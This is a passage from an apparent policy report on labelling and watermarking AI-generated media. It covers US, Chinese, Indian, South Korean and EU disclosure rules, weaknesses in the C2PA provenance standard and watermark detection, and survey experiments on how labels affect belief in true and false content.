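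Disclosure rules are harder to enforce for open models. AB 853 bars hosting sites from offering a generative system that doesn't put disclosures in its output, which covers some components that the AI Act does not. But the site has no control over a model once a user has downloaded it, and every watermark for open models that Fábrega and colleagues know of is trivial to remove. SB 1000's rules for licensed systems assume an offender who can be identified and will respond to a notice. The company has no duty to look for violations, but if it knows that an identifiable licensee has made its system non-compliant, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

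SB 1000 has few exemptions. One, which lasts until 2029, covers systems designed mainly as assistive technology. Some people with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy speak their own words through an AI voice. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned that marking such speech would misdescribe it and might reveal the speaker's disability. Companies that falsely claim the exemption face a penalty of $50,000 a day, compared with the ordinary $5,000. At the ordinary rate, a company that ignored one duty for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million, which would be a serious sum for a start-up but not for a company the size of Google.

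### Can a state make a satirist add a label?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it, so laws that require speakers to label their own work can be challenged under it. When a law regulates political speech because of its content, American courts usually ask whether the state has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means. Speech doesn't lose protection just because it is false. Louisiana's governor vetoed a disclosure bill in 2024, citing the First Amendment and the need for further study.

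The leading case is *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire online, made a mock campaign advert in which Kamala Harris, in a cloned voice, called herself a "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it. That September, California enacted two laws aimed at such material, and Kohls sued. AB 2839 banned distributing certain deceptive election content, and allowed satire only with a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content in the months before an election.

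He objected to the label partly on practical grounds. On a video, its words had to be at least as large as the largest other text, and he argued that this would fill the screen and ruin the joke. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, agreed that the law was probably unconstitutional and blocked most of it. He thought the state could use less restrictive means, above all relying on other people to answer false speech with true speech. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He also ruled against AB 2655, because a federal statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Neither law was in effect in June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

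California replied that fair elections are a compelling interest, that a convincing fake can spread faster than any correction, and that satirists can still publish if they add the label. The Federal Communications Commission made a broader argument in 2024, when it proposed that broadcasters disclose AI in political adverts. It tentatively concluded that disclosure would serve the First Amendment's goals by helping voters judge how reliable an advert was.

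The state has a much stronger case for requiring a label on an advert that passes off a fake speech as real than on a parody. A label on the advert spoils only the deception. A parody already relies on its audience to see that it is fake, so a label adds little information and may ruin the effect. But lawmakers have to distinguish the two in advance, and people can share a parody without its context.

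California's narrower law, AB 2355, requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material in their adverts, and the committee does not list it among the blocked laws. Campaigns already have to say who paid for an advert, and they are easy to find, unlike the anonymous accounts that voters have more reason to fear. The constitutional limits therefore seem to shift disclosure duties towards the speakers who are already the most accountable.

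A hidden mark added by the AI company avoids part of this dispute because it doesn't interrupt anyone's message, but it can threaten anonymity. Utah's law requires a disclosure to name the content's initial author and anyone who later modified it. California, by contrast, forbids its checking tools to reveal personal information without the person's express consent.

### China, India and South Korea

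China's labelling rules are meant partly to make content traceable to its source. The table compares the Asian rules with the American ones.

| Rules | In force | Main worry | Who must act | Content covered | Exemptions and lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2026; platforms 2027; cameras 2028 | Deceived consumers | AI providers, platforms, hosting sites, camera makers | Images, video, audio | Minor edits; some video games; assistive technology until 2029 |
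| US state election laws | Varies | Deceived voters | Mostly campaigns and other advertisers | Political communications | Vary by state |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Rumour and untraceable content | AI providers, platforms, app stores, users | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Visible label optional on request, with records kept |
| India's amended IT rules | February 2026 | Impersonation and unlawful fakes | AI tools, platforms, uploaders | Realistic audio and visual content | Routine editing; good-faith documents and teaching material |
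| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Users unaware that they are dealing with AI | AI businesses | Output of generative AI | Unobtrusive notice for art |

China's 2025 measures build on its 2022 "deep synthesis" rules, which require providers to verify their users' real identities and to have procedures for refuting rumours. The newer measures call for a label that people can see or hear on content that might confuse the public. They also call for a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Because providers verify identities, an official who finds a file with its metadata intact could go to the provider and perhaps from there to the person who made it, whom European marks are deliberately designed not to identify.

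Chinese platforms must check a file's metadata for a hidden AI label and then use one of three notices. If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If it doesn't, but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform labels the content as possibly synthetic. If the platform finds only traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected synthetic. These three notices convey uncertainty more accurately than a single "AI" badge.

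The Chinese rules are also written for a more hostile user than most of the American bills are. Anyone who publishes synthetic content online must declare it, and private individuals have no general exemption as they do in Europe. The rules forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. A user can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider must first spell out the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months. Nemecek and colleagues describe enforcement as uneven even under China's more directive model.

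India relies on the liability of online companies to enforce labelling. Its rules on "synthetically generated information", in force since 20 February 2026, cover audio and visual content that depicts a person or event and that people would probably take for real. Services that create such content must label it prominently and embed lasting metadata where feasible. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label what is synthetic. A platform that knowingly lets violations pass risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, so it has a strong reason to label or remove doubtful items.

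India's draft rules of October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image, but the final rules require only that it be prominent. India also relies heavily on removing content. The final rules prohibit some synthetic content even if it is labelled, including sexual images made without consent and forged documents. In the same amendment, the government cut the time platforms have to obey certain removal orders from 36 hours to three.

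South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the mildest of the three. Businesses that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with it and indicate that its output is synthetic. Sounds, images and videos that are hard to distinguish from reality need a clear notice, though it may be unobtrusive in a work of art. Someone who only uses a tool and posts the result has no duty under the Act. The Act is meant to promote the AI industry as well as public trust in it, and the government promised not to fine companies for at least the first year.

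In South Korea, a separate law bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labelled, and allows labelled ones at other times. The legislators evidently doubted that a label would protect voters shortly before an election.

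## What a mark can prove, and against which attackers

Most labelling laws don't specify which attackers a mark has to withstand. C2PA does so for signed metadata in *Security Considerations*, a threat model it wrote for version 2.0 of its standard, which has since reached version 2.4. The threat model assumes an attacker who can read every public file and its metadata, use signing software like any other customer, and publish to a large audience. The attacker doesn't start with anyone else's secret signing keys but may try to steal some. C2PA leaves out attacks by quantum computers and doesn't estimate how likely any attack is.

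### Attacks on signed metadata

C2PA describes more than twenty threats. The table shows how a check of the signature turns out under the main ones.

| Attack | Result of a check |
|---|---|
| Change a statement in the record, or delete part of it | The check fails |
| Attach a genuine record to a different picture | The check fails, because the hash doesn't match |
| Delete the whole record | There is nothing to check, unless a registry holds a copy |
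| Steal a signing key, or trick an issuer into granting one | The signature is valid until someone revokes the key and checking programs learn of it |
| Get a legitimate tool to sign a misleading statement | The signature is valid |
| Make a picture whose fingerprint matches another picture's | A registry may return the wrong record |
| Photograph a fake scene on a screen | The signature is valid |
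| Obtain a certificate in a name that resembles a trusted one | The signature is valid, but viewers may misread the name |

Cryptography deals with the first two attacks. Protection against most of the others depends on companies guarding their keys and on viewers looking closely at who signed. The Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers threat modelling, suggests that C2PA should have listed what each kind of company must do, such as protecting the keys inside cameras from extraction.

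C2PA promises that a checking program can detect tampering with the record and changes to the protected part of the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Enis Golaszewski and colleagues, reports that versions 2.2 to 2.4 keep neither promise. The underlying cryptography is sound, but the rules for using it leave gaps. The worst gap is that C2PA doesn't require programs to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked, so a stolen key can remain useful long after the theft is discovered. In one case, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

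Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and the checking programs gave no warning. They changed the location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores location outside the protected part of the file. C2PA's promise excludes this unprotected data so that people can delete private details later, but a viewer who sees a location next to a valid signature will probably trust both.

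Even a genuine provenance record can later fail verification. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. According to C2PA's threat model, people can check records indefinitely, even after the signer's certificate expires. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard adopted some of the critics' suggestions, and version 2.4 adopted none.

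### What a valid signature shows

Even if all of this worked perfectly, a correctly signed statement could still be false or incomplete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, conclude that trust in signed content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Critics aren't the only ones who hold this view, since Young, Vaughan and colleagues work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

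Since version 2.0, C2PA has treated the signer as software or hardware rather than a person or organisation. A newspaper can add a statement about its identity, but C2PA doesn't define how to prove it. A viewer may therefore know which editing program signed a picture but not whether the person using it was honest.

A missing record proves even less. C2PA's *Harms Modelling*, which considers how the standard could hurt people, warns viewers against distrusting content for lacking credentials. Some people have good reasons not to use them, and others may be unable to because they have an old device or pirated software.

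### Cameras that sign photographs

A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, which may later help the photographer rebut a claim that AI made the picture. The camera's processor computes a hash of the image and signs the record with a key stored in the camera. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do this in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

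The weak point is the path between the sensor and the signing software. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that the software can't verify whether the pixels it receives came from the device's own sensor. If someone feeds a fake video stream into the device, the software will sign it as it would real video. C2PA describes the same attack on a camera.

Young and colleagues argue that cameras should sign photographs in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that other software can't interfere with. They don't think results from an ordinary offline camera can deserve high confidence. Since version 2.3, C2PA's certification programme has given signing certificates security levels, so a checking tool could present a photograph from a well-protected camera differently from one signed by an ordinary app. But even a perfectly secure camera will sign a photograph of a television. If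 the screen shows an AI picture of a flooded high street, the record will correctly show that a camera took the photograph, and a viewer may conclude that there was a flood.

### What a record reveals about people

A detailed record can also expose whoever made the picture. C2PA warns that if only a few people share a signing certificate, someone can collect the photographs signed with it and identify the photographer from clues such as a neighbourhood or a family's faces. Somebody who gets hold of the camera could confirm that it took the photographs. Being identified could be dangerous for a person who films police violence. C2PA suggests using each certificate only once or sharing it among many people, and Microsoft has released a prototype of privacy-protecting signing methods.

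Deleting a name from the record may not hide it, because a hash of the deleted statement remains. An attacker with a list of ten suspects could compute the hash for each name and see which one matches. To prevent this, C2PA has the signing tool add a salt, a random number, to the statement before computing the hash. With a salt of 16 bytes, the attacker would have up to $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ versions of each name to try. The salt doesn't help if a registry still holds an earlier copy of the record with the name in it.

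Viewers can lose privacy too. Some records link to material on another server, and if a program fetches it automatically, whoever runs the server can see the viewer's internet address. C2PA also considers an attacker who hides a banned image in the history of a harmless one, so that people who open the harmless image appear to have viewed the banned one.

Privacy is also why C2PA made the check for revoked certificates optional. C2PA permits only one method, in which a program asks an online service about a particular certificate, and this can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer programs to download a list of all revoked certificates. That reveals much less, but C2PA forbids it. If they are right, C2PA has weakened its security without getting the best available privacy.

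C2PA's *Harms Modelling* acknowledges that states could misuse the system for surveillance, including by passing laws. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, objected that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice didn't address privacy in its main measure on marking, which covers signed metadata, though it did in two others. WITNESS didn't think general data protection law was enough. The final Code encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata, and to store them separately if a user asks for them or they are strictly necessary.

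### Watermark detection as a statistical test

The number of bits in a watermark partly determines how much damage its detector can tolerate. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a 256-bit watermark and counts it as present if at least 192 bits (75%) are correct. Unmarked pictures averaged 50.2% correct bits, about what chance would give, and freshly watermarked ones averaged 99.9%.

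If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses, the chance that at least 192 of 256 are correct is about one in four quadrillion. The detector can therefore tolerate 64 wrong bits and still produce far fewer false alarms than one that tolerates only two wrong bits in a 32-bit key. Even at one false alarm per million, a platform that scanned a billion real photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand.

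It is harder to reach such rates with text. Suppose that at each step a secret key marks half of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as favoured. Unmarked text contains favoured tokens 50% of the time, and suppose that watermarked text contains them 60% of the time. In a passage of $n$ tokens, the watermarked text will on average exceed the unmarked level by

$$z = \frac{0.6n - 0.5n}{\sqrt{0.25\,n}} = 0.2\sqrt{n}$$

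standard deviations. To limit false alarms to one in a million, the detector has to require about 4.75 standard deviations, which the typical watermarked passage reaches at around 560 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the detector would find about 94% of watermarked passages, but at 200 tokens only about one in forty. A lower threshold would catch more of the short passages but also accuse more human writers of using AI.

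Predictable text makes the problem worse, because after the words "the capital of France is", almost any model will write "Paris", whether or not the key favours it. If half of the tokens are that predictable, the share of favoured tokens falls from 60% to 55%, and the passage has to be four times as long to give the same confidence. Paraphrasing can weaken the pattern further, and Young and colleagues consider every text watermarking method vulnerable to it.

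In the EU's Code, Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to watermark free text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, though they accept that the result may be unreliable. Shorter text needs no watermark, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Companies may restrict a text detector to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because a weak result could mislead the public. Someone who receives a suspicious 300-word email might therefore have no way to check it, even if it carries a watermark.

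### Hard to remove or hard to forge

An AI watermark should be hard to remove, but one that meets this goal may be too easy to forge to work as a signature. To find the mark after cropping and compression, a detector has to accept many altered versions of a marked picture, and it may then also accept pictures that the AI company never made.

*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found this trade-off in existing image watermarks. Stable Signature resisted forgery but was easy to remove, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but not forgery. The paper's own method identified the owner correctly in 99% of removal tests and 96.3% of forgery tests. The trade-off may therefore be avoidable, but the tests covered only three kinds of removal and three of forgery, and real attackers can try others.

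Researchers have begun to treat resistance to forgery as a separate goal. *Reject and Report* (2026) proposes image-generator watermarks that make forgeries evident. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness and unforgeability separately for text, so designers can set different requirements for each. Its mathematical guarantees measure alteration by the number of positions at which two strings differ, and the paper acknowledges that this may not cover a wide class of removal attacks. A paraphrase, for example, can change nearly every position while keeping the meaning.

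In research on watermark removal, attackers have mostly had the advantage. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. They also report that the winning entry in a 2024 removal contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, stripped several kinds of watermark while keeping the images' visual quality high. Attackers can also forge watermarks. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) reviews attacks that extract a watermark's pattern and transfer it to unmarked content. Much of this research used published watermarks, which are easier to study than a company's secret one, so the success rates may not apply to every commercial product.

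A public detector can help attackers by showing them whether an attempt has worked. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their detectors to everyone. The EU's Code nonetheless requires a public detector for images, audio and video that the public may see, and it encourages companies to limit how many queries a user can make. Europe is probably right to accept the risk, because a suspicious viewer can't use a mark that only its maker can read.

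### The tests in the European Code

Bontcheva and colleagues require two layers of marking for most images, audio and video because they think no single technique meets all of the AI Act's requirements. A company may later switch to one technique if it can show that the technique works at least as well as the two layers.

Measure 3.3 of the Code separates ordinary handling from attacks. Marks should survive compression, screenshots, cropping, mirroring and changes of format. They should also survive paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, printing and scanning, and being filmed on a screen. Companies must also assess malicious copying, removal, regeneration and modification of marks. This threat model is fuller than any in the American bills, and it includes forgery, which comes under copying.

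But the Code sets no minimum score. Companies decide which attacks are plausible for their product and may use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. The Code also measures resistance to attack by whether the system can detect tampering with a mark. This measure works better for forgery than for removal, because a fully erased watermark leaves nothing to examine.

For AI systems that run on a user's own computer, the Code relaxes the rule that companies must keep the signing key secret, because secrecy may be impossible there. Anyone who extracted the key could sign any content with it, so a signature made with that key would be poor evidence of where the content came from.

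### When two marks contradict each other

A second layer of marking helps only if somebody compares it with the first. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with an AI model, watermarked them and attached signed C2PA records in two versions. One version listed AI as the picture's creator. The other listed only an edit by a program and left out the field that discloses an AI origin, which C2PA doesn't require signers to fill in. With the misleading record, all 500 pictures had both a valid signature and a watermark that identified them as synthetic.

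The researchers submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. With the honest record attached, the site identified the picture as AI-generated. With the misleading record, it presented the picture as human-edited and didn't mention AI. It did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from a trusted issuer would have avoided the warning.

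The contradiction persisted after compression, a 10% crop and a simulated screenshot, and even the most damaged watermark had 90% of its bits correct. A joint check, which flags a file if the detector finds an AI watermark and a valid record doesn't disclose AI, sorted all 3,500 test files correctly. The files were easy to sort because unmarked pictures scored around 50% and marked ones at least 90%, with the threshold set at 75%. With a weaker watermark, some files would have been misclassified.

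The experiment shows that the specification allows such contradictions, but not how common they are, because the researchers wrote the misleading record themselves. They argue that lightly editing an AI picture in a commercial program such as Photoshop could produce the same result, but they don't report trying it. A contradiction also doesn't prove intent to deceive, since a person may really have edited an AI picture. It does show that the record is incomplete, which gives a platform good reason to look more closely, and the check needs only existing tools. If someone removes the watermark first, only the misleading record remains and the joint check finds nothing wrong.

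### Five people a mark might have to stop

Here are five people who might spread misleading content, ranked from the one against whom marks work best to the one against whom they work worst:

1. A careless reposter shares an AI picture without intending to deceive anyone. A good watermark will usually survive this, and the reposter has no reason to attack it.
2. A casual deceiver makes a fake with a mainstream tool and posts it as real. Marks can work here too, provided that the tool adds a robust watermark and the platform looks for it. A deceiver who has heard of metadata may delete it and think the job is done.
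3. A skilled remover knows about the watermark and attacks it. Marks then raise the cost of deception and catch failed attempts, but published research gives little reason to expect them to hold.
4. A user of an unmarked open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, produces fakes that never had a mark. Only forensic detection or ordinary investigation can help.
5. A forger puts an AI mark on real content. In this case the mark itself does the damage, because platforms and viewers who trust it will dismiss a true picture.

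It can take less expertise to run an unmarked model than to remove a good watermark, so better watermarks may lead determined deceivers to switch to unmarked models. WITNESS named open-weight models as one of four areas where the Code's second draft needed strengthening. Under the final Code, companies that release models under open-source licences only have to advise users not to tamper with metadata marks, while other companies must forbid it in their terms or documentation.

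Young and colleagues call it a reversal attack when someone makes real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. They suggest that verification sites show which part of a picture was edited, along with thumbnails of the images that went into it. If AI had changed one corner of the wallpaper in a photograph of a politician taking a bribe, viewers could then see that the politician and the money were in the original, which they could not learn from a bare "AI" notice. Young and colleagues also recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators.

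### A mark as evidence of deception

If deceivers remove marks more often than other people do, a mark can be evidence that an item is harmless. Suppose that, of 100 items, 70 are real, 28 are synthetic but harmless, and 2 are synthetic and deceptive. Suppose also that marks survive on 60% of the harmless synthetic items and 10% of the deceptive ones, and that no real item has a mark. The expected numbers are as follows.

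| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 70 |
| Harmless synthetic | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Deceptive synthetic | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | 17 | 83 |
| Share that is deceptive | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The mark is excellent evidence of origin here, because every marked item is synthetic. It is only weak evidence about deception, and it counts against deception, since a marked item is about half as likely to be deceptive as an unmarked one. A missing mark isn't much of a warning either, because almost 98% of unmarked items are real or harmless.

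The result depends on how often marks survive on deceptive items:

| Marks survive on this share of deceptive items | Deceptive share of marked items | Deceptive share of unmarked items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 17.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 1.0% |

The reversal comes at 17.1% because marks survive on that share of the items that aren't deceptive (16.8 of 98). If marks survive on a larger share of deceptive items, a marked item is more likely to be deceptive than an unmarked one. That could well be the case if most deceivers are casual users who leave the watermark alone. But even if deceivers lost marks no more often than anyone else, 14 out of 15 marked items would be harmless, so a platform that removed or buried everything with a mark would mostly be punishing people who hadn't deceived anyone.

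The better honest users comply, the larger the share of deceptive items on which marks must survive before a mark is evidence of deception. If marks survived on all 28 harmless synthetic items, that share would have to exceed 28.6%.

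## Experiments on whether labels correct false belief

Even a mark that survives every attack prevents deception only if people who see the resulting label stop believing the fake. Researchers test this in survey experiments by showing one random group a post with a label and another the same post without it, then comparing how much each group believes the post.

The easiest case for a label is a fake that has been labeled correctly. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this case, run with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw a label in a small banner under the image, and a control group saw no label. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main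 claim.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the label would be less convinced than a random person who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The largest effect, 0.34, came from a label in the second experiment that said the image was made with AI and warned that it could mislead people.

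The plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. That is a poor result for a rule meant to slow the spread of fakes, although people sometimes share a picture they don't believe, for instance to mock it. The experiments didn't test behaviour with higher stakes, such as giving money to a bogus flood appeal. Some participants said they didn't notice the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. More people would presumably miss it in a crowded feed, so it may affect belief less there.

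Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether the labels helped people recognise falsehoods or just made them doubt anything labelled.

### Doubting true and false items alike

A label about origin goes on true and false AI content alike. A better measure of whether it protects people is discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false ones. Take two posts with AI pictures of floods, one about a flood that happened and one about a flood that didn't. These invented numbers show what different labels might do:

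| | Believe the true post | Believe the false post | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| "AI-generated" on both posts | 62% | 32% | 30 points |
| "False" on the false post only | 70% | 32% | 38 points |

The AI label cuts belief in the false flood post by eight points, but fewer people also believe the post about the real flood, and they are no better at telling the two apart than before. A researcher who tested only the false post would miss this and might call the label a success.

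Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found almost exactly this with news headlines. In their first experiment, in late summer 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half of the headlines were true. People had written eight of the 16, and ChatGPT had written the other eight from the text of the same articles. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. A "False" label, which appeared only on false headlines, lowered them by 9.33 points. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so the lower ratings came from the AI label and not from worse writing.

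Most of these studies use volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample, 3,861 people from a British panel recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range, and slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about online misinformation.

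That is reassuring for anyone who fears labels will make people distrust everything they read. But the experiment used one topic and had no false article for comparison, so it can't measure how well readers tell true articles from false ones. Participants may also have been reacting to ChatGPT specifically, because the experiment named it.

The penalty doesn't appear in every study of text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on policy messages with 1,601 Americans. The great majority of participants who saw a label believed it about who wrote the message, but the labels had no significant effect on how accurate people judged the messages to be or on whether they would share them.

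For realistic images, the most informative experiment is by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025, 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU, judged 24 news-like posts each. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images, six posts for each combination. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of some images, and in one of those groups a third of the images were mislabelled. For each post, participants answered yes or no to a question about its claim, such as whether a mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. Compared with the control group, the groups with labels did as follows:

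| Claim | Image | Correct answers with labels present |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | More |
| True | AI-generated | Fewer |
| False | Human-made | Fewer |
| True | Human-made | No clear change |

The improvement in the first row was small. People rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. When AI images were labeled, people also rejected more true claims that came with them and accepted more false claims that came with ordinary photographs. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, rather than paying the closer attention that lawmakers might hope for.

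To measure discernment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a statistic called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ and $F$ are the shares of true and false claims, respectively, that a person accepts, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who guesses scores zero, and a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" doesn't affect the score. Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. At those averages, a person with no such tendency would judge about 59% of claims correctly without labels and 58% with them. The drop was barely statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels failed to help than that they did harm.

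A fair objection to the second row of the table is that the researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Few news organisations illustrate real events with realistic AI pictures, and participants may reasonably have wondered why anyone would. If this practice remains rare, the penalty on true claims will matter less for news than for charities, small businesses and others that use AI pictures honestly.

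Still, a much larger project had a similar result. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 participants, on political news posts. Labels on AI images reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. In two experiments on deepfakes that Höltervennhoff and colleagues review, warnings made viewers more suspicious of both real and fake videos.

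An origin label can still improve discernment across a whole feed if it lands on false items more often than on true ones. Suppose that it lowers belief by $d$ points wherever it appears, and that it appears on a share $f$ of false items and a share $t$ of true ones. Average belief then falls by $df$ for false items and by $dt$ for true ones, so discernment changes by

$$d(f - t).$$

With $d = 8$, labels on 30% of false items and 10% of true ones would raise discernment by 1.6 points, and reversing the two shares would lower it by the same amount. The second case is a real possibility because deceivers have a reason to remove marks and honest users don't.

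### What readers take the label to mean

Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find out why people doubt true headlines labeled "AI-generated," bringing their total to 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. They told some people that the label meant AI had improved the clarity and style of the text, others that AI had written a first draft, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label reduced belief only among people given the last explanation and people given none, who evidently assumed that no human had been involved.

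This assumption would be roughly right for some text in Europe, because the AI Act exempts edited articles from labelling, so labels go mostly on articles that nobody has checked. It would often be wrong for deepfakes, which have no such exemption.

Unfamiliarity may explain part of the penalty too. Before showing the article on basic income, Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. They expected the explanation to increase the penalty, but it reduced it. Their estimates imply that the label lowered ratings by about 0.24 points on the accuracy scale without the explanation and about 0.08 with it. More than half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, which would be unusual now. The penalty on text may therefore have shrunk since 2024.

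A label's wording affects at least what people say it means. MIT Sloan describes a working paper that compared terms in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. People associated "AI generated" with content made using AI, but associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

When people judge actual posts, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels may reduce belief about equally. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025. Six had real news photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered images. A control group saw no labels, one group saw "AI-generated" on three of the AI images, and another saw "Misleading" on three of them. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. The two labels lowered belief in the labeled images by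 almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Both labels came with small print that mentioned AI, which may have made them seem more alike, or participants may have read either label as a general warning to be careful.

This effect is about twice as large as the one Wittenberg and colleagues found for the plain AI label, and discernment also improved. But in the German experiment every AI image showed something false and every photograph showed something true, so anyone who took "AI" to mean "false" was always right. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and very few were over 65, so the study can't show whether labels help older people, who may well be easier to deceive.

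A more detailed label might avoid misleading people about how much AI did. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested three levels of detail on AI images with 105 participants. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but didn't change how people engaged with the posts. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) compared ten designs with different wording, colours, positions and amounts of detail. All ten led people to believe that the content was AI-made, and none changed engagement, though people trusted some designs more than others.

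*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a social media feed in which creators credit AI much as a film credits its crew. Viewers can open the credits to see which technique the creator used and why, and sometimes the original image and an outline of the altered area. Fifteen American viewers looked at nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, then completed a survey. On average, they rated the credibility of a fully AI-generated image at 1.53 out of 5, a partly generated one at 2.33 and an ordinary one at 4.27. These scores are weak evidence of the credits' effect, because the pictures differed in content and no group saw them without credits.

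The more useful result is that viewers could approve of a disclosure without believing the picture. For an AI image of a world leader, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.53 and their trust in the image's authenticity at 1.73. This seems sensible, since a person can appreciate a creator's honesty and still refuse to treat the image as evidence.

However, detailed credits depend on creators filling them in correctly, and many didn't. When fifteen creators described the same fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", but two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup", which can't apply to a still image. Three creators supplied links to AI chat logs from other tasks for a picture that had no chat log. These creators weren't trying to deceive anyone, so a detailed public record would probably contain many honest mistakes as well as lies.

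### What happens to items without a label

Labels also affect whether people believe the unlabeled items around them. Researchers first noticed this with fact-checks, when Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made people believe the headlines without warnings a little more, including false ones. They called this the implied truth effect. Readers seemed to assume that somebody had checked every headline and that those without warnings had passed.

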